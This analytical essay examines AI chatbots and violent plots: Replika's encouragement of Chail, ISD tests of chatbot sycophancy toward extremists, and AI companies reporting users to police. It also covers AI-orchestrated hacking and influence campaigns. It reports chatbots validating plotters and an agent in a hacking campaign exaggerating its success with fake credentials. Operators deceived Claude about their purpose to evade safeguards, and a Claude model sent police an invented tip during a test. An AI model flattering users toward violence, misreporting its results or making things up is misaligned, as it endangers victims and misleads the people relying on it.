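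A friend who hears about a plot may be horrified, argue with the plotter or call the police. Varga argues that plotters meet this kind of resistance from families, friends and colleagues, and that AI conversations reduce it. Many chatbots are rewarded in training for answers that people like, which can make them tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy. Someone who describes a grievance to a chatbot may therefore get sympathy when a brother would have told him to calm down.

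Varga founded a company that has developed a system for monitoring conversations with AI, so he has a professional interest in the problem. He also goes too far in suggesting that radicalisation through AI produces no outward signs until very late. The conversations were private in most of the cases he describes, but people close to a plotter can still notice a change in his behaviour, as Livelsberger's wife did.

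Friends do not always hold a plotter back. Many lone attackers in Schuurman's sample had contact with other extremists, whose approval may have helped them act. A mainstream chatbot could be more cautious than such contacts. The chatbot's effect depends on whom it replaces, and in Chail's case it may have replaced nobody. He was lonely, his twin sister had left for university, and his grandmother had died.

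Chail and Sarai exchanged about 5,000 messages, according to Varga, or more than 200 a day. Hilliard's extracts show the chatbot encouraging him. On 13 December, Chail asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. On 24 December, he told it he would die the next day. It said it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

In the extracts that Hilliard quotes, the chatbot objects to Chail's death but never to the Queen's. On 11 December, in a conversation about his own death, it told him that his purpose was to live, and he credited that remark with stopping him. He expected guards to kill him, so a reason to live was also a reason not to attack. The remark would have meant much less to a plotter who planned to escape.

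Two psychiatrists saw a risk in the chatbot's support, though they disagreed about much else. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, considered him psychotic at the time and thought that loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, who gave evidence for the prosecution, did not think Chail was psychotic but said that the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Chail told Dr Brown that the prospect of being united with the chatbot, Sarai, after death was quite a big motive, even though it had told him to live.

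No one can know what would have happened without Sarai. Chail might have given up in early December, or he might have reached the castle grounds with no memory that could change his mind. He had already kept to the plan for most of a year, even after failing to get into the armed forces, which suggests that he did not need a chatbot to keep going. But his mental state was getting worse, which could have made Sarai's encouragement matter more in the last weeks.

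Other claims of this kind are still allegations. Lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that ChatGPT kept track of the attacker's grievances for months and expressed empathy. One complaint calls ChatGPT a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally".

### Measuring agreement and dissuasion

For the ISD study *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) examined about 1,800 test responses from ten chatbots and AI companions. The testers raised antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant themes in three phases: a first encounter with extremist ideas, the reinforcement of existing beliefs, and movement towards harmful action. The researchers then graded whether each reply challenged the user or made matters worse.

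Arya, Gab.ai's chatbot, gave high-risk answers 162 times out of 180 (90 per cent). The figure for mainstream systems was about one in 30, and more than half of them gave responses that challenged or redirected the user. Companion chatbots were riskier than general-purpose ones because they were more likely to uncritically validate a user's feelings or beliefs.

That finding gives some support to a warning by Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws. According to GNET, Hall sees the popularity of sex chatbots as a sign that terrorist chatbots could radicalise people in a new way. Arya's results suggest that a chatbot's design matters more than whether its users want romance. People who want agreement can choose a chatbot that provides it.

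Dukić and colleagues also found that risk rose during conversations. The average score for mainstream systems went from 1.6 to 2.1 on a scale of one to five, which is still near the safe end, but the tests were short compared with a real attachment. If Sarai wrote half of the 5,000 messages, it produced as many replies in two days as any tested system did in the whole study. Nobody knows whether the scores would level off or keep rising over weeks.

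Replies also did not become noticeably firmer as the testers moved closer to harmful action. Once a system had adopted a style of response, it tended to keep it. A friend who had put up with months of complaints might change his attitude at the first mention of a weapon, but a chatbot with this habit could fail to object at that point, when objecting would do the most good.

The same study provides the best evidence from these tests that chatbots can dissuade people from violence. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down while recognising signs of radicalisation. Engadget reports that it was also the only one that "reliably discouraged" simulated teenage attackers in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Two groups using different methods found that a chatbot can do more than refuse to help. Neither test involved anyone who wanted to hurt people, so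 the tests measured the chatbots' responses but not whether those responses would change a real attacker's mind.

Refusing and dissuading can also conflict. If Replika had closed Chail's account on 5 December, when he announced that he was an assassin, it would have spared him almost three weeks of encouragement, but it would also have ended the conversation six days before the remark that he said changed his mind. Closing an account may be safer when the chatbot keeps agreeing with the user, while a firm reply may be better when it can hold his attention and challenge him. A person who could take over the conversation might do better than either.

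A chatbot's small effect on wavering people could matter more than a larger effect on determined ones. Suppose 100 people each tell a chatbot about an attack they are planning, and without it ten would have acted and 90 would have given up. If the chatbot dissuades one in ten of the determined people but keeps one in 30 of the others going, it prevents one attack and adds three, so the total rises from ten to twelve. The three would probably appear in court files or news reports, while the person it dissuaded would probably tell nobody. Chail's change of mind is known because he was already inside the castle grounds, holding the crossbow, when it happened.

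## Chat records and reports to the police

Chail told his chatbot what he was planning and hid it from almost everyone else. Someone who confides in a hosted model leaves a written record with a company, which may pass it to the police. In 2026, police in Brazil and the United States arrested at least three people after an AI company reported their conversations. But in February of that year, a teenager in Canada killed eight people, about eight months after OpenAI had banned her account over violent chats without telling the police. Hosted models have therefore given plots a new way to fail, though a company will miss many plotters unless it also reports many harmless people.

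### From the chat window to the police

The company can give a conversation to the police voluntarily, or the police can demand it from the company with a legal order or find it on the user's phone or computer.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company decides whom to report. Automated systems scan users' messages and behavior for warning signs. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, a method and a date.

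*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes further measures that OpenAI added in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when somebody seems fixated on seriously hurting another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These measures may interrupt a plan, but they also stop OpenAI from seeing what the person would have written next.

Anthropic seems to work similarly. An arrest report quoted in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes automatic monitoring for threatening content, followed by human review of severe cases. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets it share data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Google's general policy on government requests has for years allowed it to volunteer information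 that could prevent a death or serious physical injury, and the policy lists bomb threats and school shootings as examples. These policies permit Anthropic and Google to report, while OpenAI states that it reports whenever a case meets its threshold. In practice, each company judges for itself how dangerous somebody is.

Legal demands follow stricter rules. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires American authorities to get a warrant or its equivalent before they can see what a user wrote. A subpoena can be enough for other account information. The company normally tells the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids it or a warning could put someone in danger. In an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, it can disclose data without a warrant.

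The number of demands is growing quickly. The table combines OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, which covers the second half of 2025, with the newer totals in its *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| User content, such as conversations | 75 | 62 | 146 |
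| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Total requests rose from 309 to 794, perhaps partly because more people were using ChatGPT. These figures do not include reports OpenAI makes on its own initiative. A request has to identify the account, so the police usually need a suspect before they can make one. Requests therefore probably help to convict people more often than they expose a plot.

### Arrests that began with a chat

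In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a girlfriend who had just left him. He told it he would kill her by the end of the month, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His messages grew into a detailed plan to murder her and then kill himself. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, and the company's reviewers read them and told the FBI. About six days before the arrest, the FBI passed the records to the local sheriff's office, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the arrest warrant.

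IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relaying reporting by USA Today, states that officers then visited the woman to check that she was safe and learned that she had saved screenshots of many threatening messages from him. They arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Under a plea deal, the court gave him eight years' probation and withheld a formal conviction.

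OpenAI's report may have saved the woman's life, but nobody can be sure. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. If he made the end-of-month threat in March, as the press accounts suggest, his deadline passed almost two months before the arrest, so a plotter who meant to keep to it would have had time to do so. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the FBI.

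The Brazilian case shows that a report to the police can lead to weeks in custody for someone whom no court has convicted. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, summarises an account that cites the BBC. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo, accusing him of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and his release does not show whether he was dangerous.

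In both cases, investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the farmer's lawyer has reasonably complained about this. When an informant records a suspect, a court can hear whether the informant suggested the crime, but without the replies it cannot tell whether the chatbot calmed the user down, encouraged him or helped him write a story. The replies would also help researchers, who lack them in many of the cases where plotters used AI.

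A report can reach the police much faster. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin reports that by 30 September, Anthropic had alerted the authorities, deputies had arrested her at home and prosecutors had filed a felony charge. She told them that she used AI like a "diary". *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as 15 years in prison. The charge is for the threat itself, so prosecutors do not have to prove that she planned an attack.

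In Missouri, police found an incriminating chat without help from the company. A drunken student damaged 17 vehicles in a university car park in 2025 and began confessing to ChatGPT about ten minutes after leaving. Police discovered the conversation when he gave them his phone and password, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation. Like the questions investigators recovered from Livelsberger's phone in Las Vegas, his chat helped police after the crime but could not have prevented it.

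### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that 27 others were injured. OpenAI had flagged one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

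OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026), a Canadian broadcaster, that its staff considered telling the police and decided against it. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

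Much about the conversations is still unknown. In September, the magazine Mother Jones published what it described as exchanges between the attacker and ChatGPT but did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026). The Canadian Press also reported that, the following month, OpenAI challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case. Until the full record is public, outsiders cannot judge whether the staff who wanted to call the police had seen a plan or only a disturbing interest in guns.

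In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company had not reported the account. Reviewers in June 2025 had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the rules then required. OpenAI had since made the criteria more flexible and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new rules.

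According to the letter, which was written 16 days after the attack, the work on the new criteria dates from "several months ago". OpenAI had therefore probably begun to relax its rules before the shooting, but it seems not to have reviewed the users it had already banned. Checking old bans against new criteria would be an obvious precaution, since the company has already done the hardest part by finding those users.

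The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company learned of her second account only after the police had released her name. O'Leary promised better detection of such users, a direct contact for the Canadian police and regular checks on how sensitive the automated filters are. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town and said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. By July, the government of British Columbia was planning legal action, according to Strickland's *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

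A report in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack. The police would have had more than seven months, but they would have needed grounds to act against a teenager who had committed no known crime. In Southport, three referrals to prevention programmes did not stop the killer. A police visit might still have led to an assessment. It might also have given people around her a reason to watch her more closely, which the ban did not do.

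### Would a friend have noticed more?

Most lone attackers in the leakage studies revealed something to other people beforehand. If plotters now confide in chatbots instead, the police may lose tips from friends and gain reports from companies. The cases show that some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. The Florida man told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend did not know about the threats he was typing, and the woman with the "diary" presumably expected no one to read it.

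The cases do not show that people tell their friends less when they use a chatbot. The Florida man kept sending abusive messages to his former girlfriend while he was writing to ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been one more place where he revealed his intentions. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often plotters who used chatbots and those who didn't confided in friends.

A company has some advantages over a user's friends in noticing danger. It has his exact words, its filters run at all hours, and it is not swayed by affection or fear. A friend who hears one alarming remark at a party may dismiss it as a joke and forget it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates meant to catch danger that emerges gradually and would not be apparent from a single message.

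But a friend knows far more about the plotter than a company does. The friend may know whether there is a gun in the house, whether the plotter has stopped going to work, and whether he talks like this whenever he is drunk. OpenAI's reviewers could read that the Florida man had bought guns, but they couldn't check his home for them. A company's reviewers would also see nothing suspicious if a careful plotter asked only harmless-looking questions, but his flatmate might notice the deliveries.

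Companies can report a much smaller share of plotters than friends do and still make up for the tips lost when people confide in chatbots instead of friends, because companies also hear from people who would have told nobody. Suppose that 60 of 100 plotters would tell a friend, the other 40 would tell nobody, and one in three friends would call the police, producing 20 reports. If, once chatbots were available, only 30 plotters told a friend and the other 70 confided in a chatbot, friends would make ten reports. Companies would then need to report ten of the 70, or one in seven, to keep the total at 20. If they reported one in 20, the total would fall to between 13 and 14.

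OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police between July and September 2026, but Rijo points out that the company did not give the number of arrests, the countries involved or figures for earlier quarters. Nobody knows how many plotters used ChatGPT and escaped notice, so the proportion who were exposed is also unknown. The reports therefore cannot be used to estimate the monthly chance of exposure, which is needed to compare one plotter using AI with a group of five.

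### A thousand plotters among a billion users

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless people, because plotters are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. Over a year, its filter flags 99 per cent of the plotters and one in 1,000 of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 plotters and about a million harmless people.

Human reviewers can narrow down this group. The table assumes that each of two further checks keeps 90 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of the harmless users.

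| After this stage | Plotters remaining | Harmless users remaining | Plotters as a share of those remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Automated filter | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| First human review | 891 | About 10,000 | 8% |
| Deeper investigation | 802 | About 100 | 89% |

The last row looks excellent, but it depends on the deeper investigation catching mistakes the first reviewers missed. If both teams read the same words, convincing crime fiction may fool them both. In the worst case, the second team adds nothing, and the police receive more than ten false reports for every plotter.

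Reviewing a million flagged users at five minutes each would also take about 50 people a year. If the filter wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 every week instead of every year, the company would need about 2,500 people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

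Alarming conversations are common even among people who threaten nobody else. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed signs of considering suicide in a given week, according to ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). A filter that flags talk of death and weapons has to distinguish these people, as well as novelists, history students and worried parents, from a handful of murderers.

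OpenAI's 200 reports a quarter come to about 800 a year, or roughly one for every million weekly users at the 2025 figure. The company therefore appears to report only the clearest threats, which limits false alarms but makes reviewers more likely to leave a real plotter unreported. It sent far more reports, nearly 127,000 in the first half of 2026, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports. An abusive image can be illegal in itself, but reviewers who read a violent message have to judge whether its author is planning violence or, for example, writing a screenplay. If companies reported violent threats on the scale of child abuse reports, the police could not follow up most of them.

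### Privacy objections and replies

The simplest objection to reporting chats is that people need somewhere to say terrible things. APPSO argues that users who fear a report may censor themselves, so the people who most need help will hide. Self-censorship could also make attacks harder to prevent. Chail said a remark by his chatbot had led him to give up, and he might never have had that conversation if he had expected the police to read it. People can also run open-weight models privately, which leaves no provider to report their chats.

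Therapists have faced a similar conflict for decades. In the 1970s, California's highest court held in the Tarasoff case that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to somebody has a duty to take reasonable steps to protect that person. Defenders of provider reports can fairly ask why a technology company should keep a secret that a therapist may not. However, a therapist belongs to a licensed profession and has met the patient, while a reviewer at an AI company works from a transcript, possibly thousands of miles from the user.

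Canada's ministers were more worried about companies failing to report threats. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that the AI minister summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa, and that the justice minister threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach. A law that punished companies for failing to report attackers would encourage them to report more people. If it imposed no penalty for false alarms, companies would have little reason to be careful about whom they reported.

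APPSO also objects to the lack of outside supervision. American law lets companies disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency but sets no detailed standards for when they should, so each company can choose its own threshold. Although this objection is the hardest to answer, it is the easiest to act on, because outsiders could supervise the reports without stopping them. A company could publish how many people it reported, how many the police judged dangerous, and how many turned out to be harmless. An independent body could read a sample of the cases, including some that reviewers dismissed.

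OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country. Without data on the outcomes of its reports to the police, readers will not be able to tell whether a rise in those reports means the company is finding more plotters or frightening more innocent people.

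### What AI adds to investigators' own work

AI can also help the police once they have a suspect or a large collection of messages. The ANOM operation collected 27 million messages from phones that the FBI secretly controlled. At five seconds per message, one full-time worker would need about 22 years to read them all. Software can translate, search and sort messages far more quickly, so detectives can focus on the most worrying ones.

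False alarms are also a much smaller problem when the police already have reason to suspect a group. Suppose 1,000 of ANOM's roughly 12,000 users had been planning a killing, and detectives used a filter as accurate as the one in the earlier example. It would again find 990 plotters, but would wrongly flag only 11 other people instead of a million. AI is therefore likely to be more useful for examining seized phones than for searching the whole population for suspects.

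Detectives still need to read the original messages, since a model can mistranslate slang or take a joke literally. OpenAI calls for such uses to preserve "appropriate human judgment and accountability" in its principles for work with police and security agencies. A false summary can be especially harmful if a busy officer treats it as fact and uses it to justify a search.

Software might also connect clues that different agencies hold. Strom and colleagues found four attacks in which the authorities had a useful clue beforehand but did not fully pursue it or pass it on. Software that compared reports might have linked some of those clues to other information, and it could help the police rank the extra tips that AI companies now send. It would help less in a case like Southport, where the authorities already had the warnings. Somebody still has to visit the person, work out whether he is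 dangerous and decide what to do.

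## Hacking and influence campaigns run with AI

Criminals who use AI, like detectives, have to check what it tells them. This problem is clearest in hacking, where AI agents already do far more of the work than in any known terrorist plot. In 2025 an agent carried out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and by 2026 extortionists and a lone activist were working in a similar way. Propaganda campaigns have changed less and still depend on people and front organisations.

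### A spying campaign run mostly by an agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among about 30 attempts.

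The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of each intrusion. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to start an attack and what data to take. In one sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The agent let a few people attack many more organisations at once than they could have without it. The group still couldn't necessarily have dismissed nine tenths of its staff, because somebody had to build the system that divided the campaign into tasks for the agent, and the group seems to have handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions.

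The agent often exaggerated its success. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An experienced team can check these claims, but a beginner might not know how.

The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, which let them continue for a while, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its busiest, the agent made several requests a second, a rate no human could match. Investigators spent the next ten days tracing the campaign, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected. Anthropic, an outsider to the plot, therefore discovered the hackers through the tool that had replaced much of their labour.

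### Hacking cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how widely this use of AI has spread.

| Who | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stole email from at least eight organisations |
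| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Broke into at least two companies and took citizens' records from a government agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software companies and their customers | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one company |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies in four days | Never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
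| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

In most of the cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attacks instead of just answering questions. The Chinese-speaking group's agents continued their research while the operators were away. The Russian spies used AI agents to repair their software when security products detected it, so detection set them back less than it once would have.

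Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The activist's campaign supports this, since it lasted a month and might previously have taken a team. The two undergraduates are a weaker example because they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

Anthropic separately reviewed 832 accounts it had banned and found that high-risk users now differ from the rest in orchestration, which means organising agents and tools to work together, and not in technical skill. Orchestration is also a skill, though perhaps easier to acquire than technical skill.

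Hackers who used AI agents still made careless mistakes. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed his server's address and several of his access credentials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) mentions a hacker who attacked South Korean banks and left the records of his Claude sessions in openly accessible folders.

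Company reports describe only the campaigns the company caught, and Anthropic chose these because they were notable rather than typical. Heavy use helped expose the 2025 campaign, so groups that use agents sparingly may be missing from the record. Some hackers used access stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made their activity look like someone else's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some operators use different companies' models for different parts of their work, so one company may see only a fragment. The reports can't show how often hackers with agents succeed or how often providers catch them.

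### Influence campaigns still need people

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two propaganda campaigns that relied heavily on older methods, even though a chatbot can write articles and comments in almost any language.

The first was a Russian campaign in Latin America, aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation. Its operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The researchers produced much of the centre's published material themselves. Because they did not know about the Russian connection, they could not reveal it, which made them safer for the operators than accomplices who knew.

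The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, but also to forge some leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. In one report, they said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish report about it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI placed the campaign in the fifth of six categories for reach, the highest category it had given to any campaign it had disrupted.

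The reports to superiors also helped to expose the campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators wanted a shortcut but that using AI "helped get them caught". Propagandists face Shapiro's terrorist's dilemma too, and when they write reports with a hosted model, they give investigators another way to find them. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so they may have misled their superiors too.

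OpenAI has found other campaigns in a similar way. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their thinking about operational security. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes an earlier Chinese case in which an OpenAI investigator said the company could not have connected a set of social media posts to a set of news articles without seeing how the operators used AI.

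The Iranian campaign got more direct help from AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Linvill thinks that a few years ago, a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce English that legitimate outlets would publish. But some of the outlets checked very little. One article appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without prior review.

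The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in its fourth category for reach and the comments in its second. The comments were probably the easiest part to automate, but they achieved the least because people had little reason to read or believe them.

A false front can also fail when somebody checks it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community. The institute's website listed UNICEF as a partner, but UNICEF denied this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Most of the campaign's posts got few views. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but notes that its effect on public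 opinion is uncertain.

### What ordinary cybercriminals do with AI

State-backed groups and large extortion gangs are a small part of cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied much more ordinary users of underground forums that anyone can join. They collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. Software sorted these by subject, and the researchers read more than 3,200 closely. They later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

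The title refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person could run AI that does the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and basic administration, but their businesses stay much the same. The researchers found signs of both but no major disruption.

AI most helped people who were already running low-profit automated schemes, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. It also saved skilled programmers time. Beginners gained little, partly because they could already download ready-made criminal tools and partly because they could not spot a chatbot's mistakes. Beginners also wanted to belong to a community of hackers, which a chatbot could not provide.

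Safeguards made a difference too. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Determined people could still find new ones, but the constant effort made it harder to build a large criminal business on a mainstream chatbot.

In 2026 many forum users began using Claude to code, mostly for the ordinary programming that any business needs. They often announced a finished project and then complained that it made no money. Some romance scammers said they were losing potential victims to chatbots. AI had made production easier, but it had not brought these people more customers or victims.

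Hughes and colleagues' conclusion is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that AI has closed the gap between state-run groups and individuals. They acknowledge that their data excludes invite-only groups and that successful criminals may keep quiet, but argue that if AI had transformed hacking, people would be selling new tools and guides on the forums. This argument is good when applied to specialised criminal software but weaker for agents, because anyone can subscribe to a mainstream one. There may be little to sell except accounts, and the researchers did find a lively trade in those.

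The two sources probably describe different people. A few groups have gained a lot from agents, while most petty criminals have not. RAND's test with Claude Code showed that an agent can complete hacking challenges with little human skill, but not that criminals have learned to profit from this ability.

### How often agents finish the job

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how well agents handle long practical tasks. It gives them freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

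The improvement is even greater when several projects have to succeed. If the results were independent, the chance of completing three projects in a row to a professional standard would have risen from one in 64,000 to about one in 14. In practice, they may not be independent, because the projects might be equally easy or equally hard, and a person could correct the agent's work between them. A criminal may also accept work that a paying client would reject.

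Agents are more dangerous to rely on when they don't admit what they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing, because they reward right answers without penalising wrong ones. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers. The firm also reports how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know, as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give these rates:

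| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These figures leave out the questions a model answers correctly, so they do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 59 per cent of the time. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and guesses on half of the other 30 gives 15 wrong answers. A weak model that gets ten right and guesses on 1 per cent of the rest gives about one wrong answer, but it leaves the other 89 questions unanswered. In a September 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, a very small model had the lowest guessing rate, 1 per cent.

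### How a confident error becomes a blunder

Someone who knows he is ignorant may look for more information, ask for help or give up. A confident wrong answer can make him think he already knows. Suppose an AI agent tells two plotters it has booked them a van, but the booking never went through. They wait in the street with their equipment for an hour, and a shopkeeper gets suspicious and calls the police. The plot would count as foiled, although the agent's error exposed it.

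An agent can also draw attention to itself. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that during a test, one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". If an agent working for a plotter contacted an outsider just as unexpectedly, the plotter might not find out until the police arrived.

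Checking a sample of an agent's work may not reveal its mistakes. Hughes and colleagues used an AI model to sort forum discussions into categories, checked its first 100 decisions and found them acceptable. After it had processed all 97,895 discussions, they discovered that it was fairly good at finding relevant ones but had put almost all of them in the wrong category. The researchers had other samples they could use instead, but plotters might not discover such a failure until the day of the attack.

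Better models could make fewer of these errors because they have more knowledge, so they need to guess less often, and are better at testing their own work. Guessing rates also vary widely, which suggests that developers can train models to flag gaps in their knowledge. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) of 2 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first published higher figures for both models, then lowered them the same day.

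However, people may check less as models improve. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 100 tasks and a wary user catches 18 of them, so two get through. A better agent makes one error in 100 tasks, but the user has stopped checking, so that one gets through. The agent makes 95 per cent fewer errors, but the number that get through has only halved.

### What carries over to physical plots

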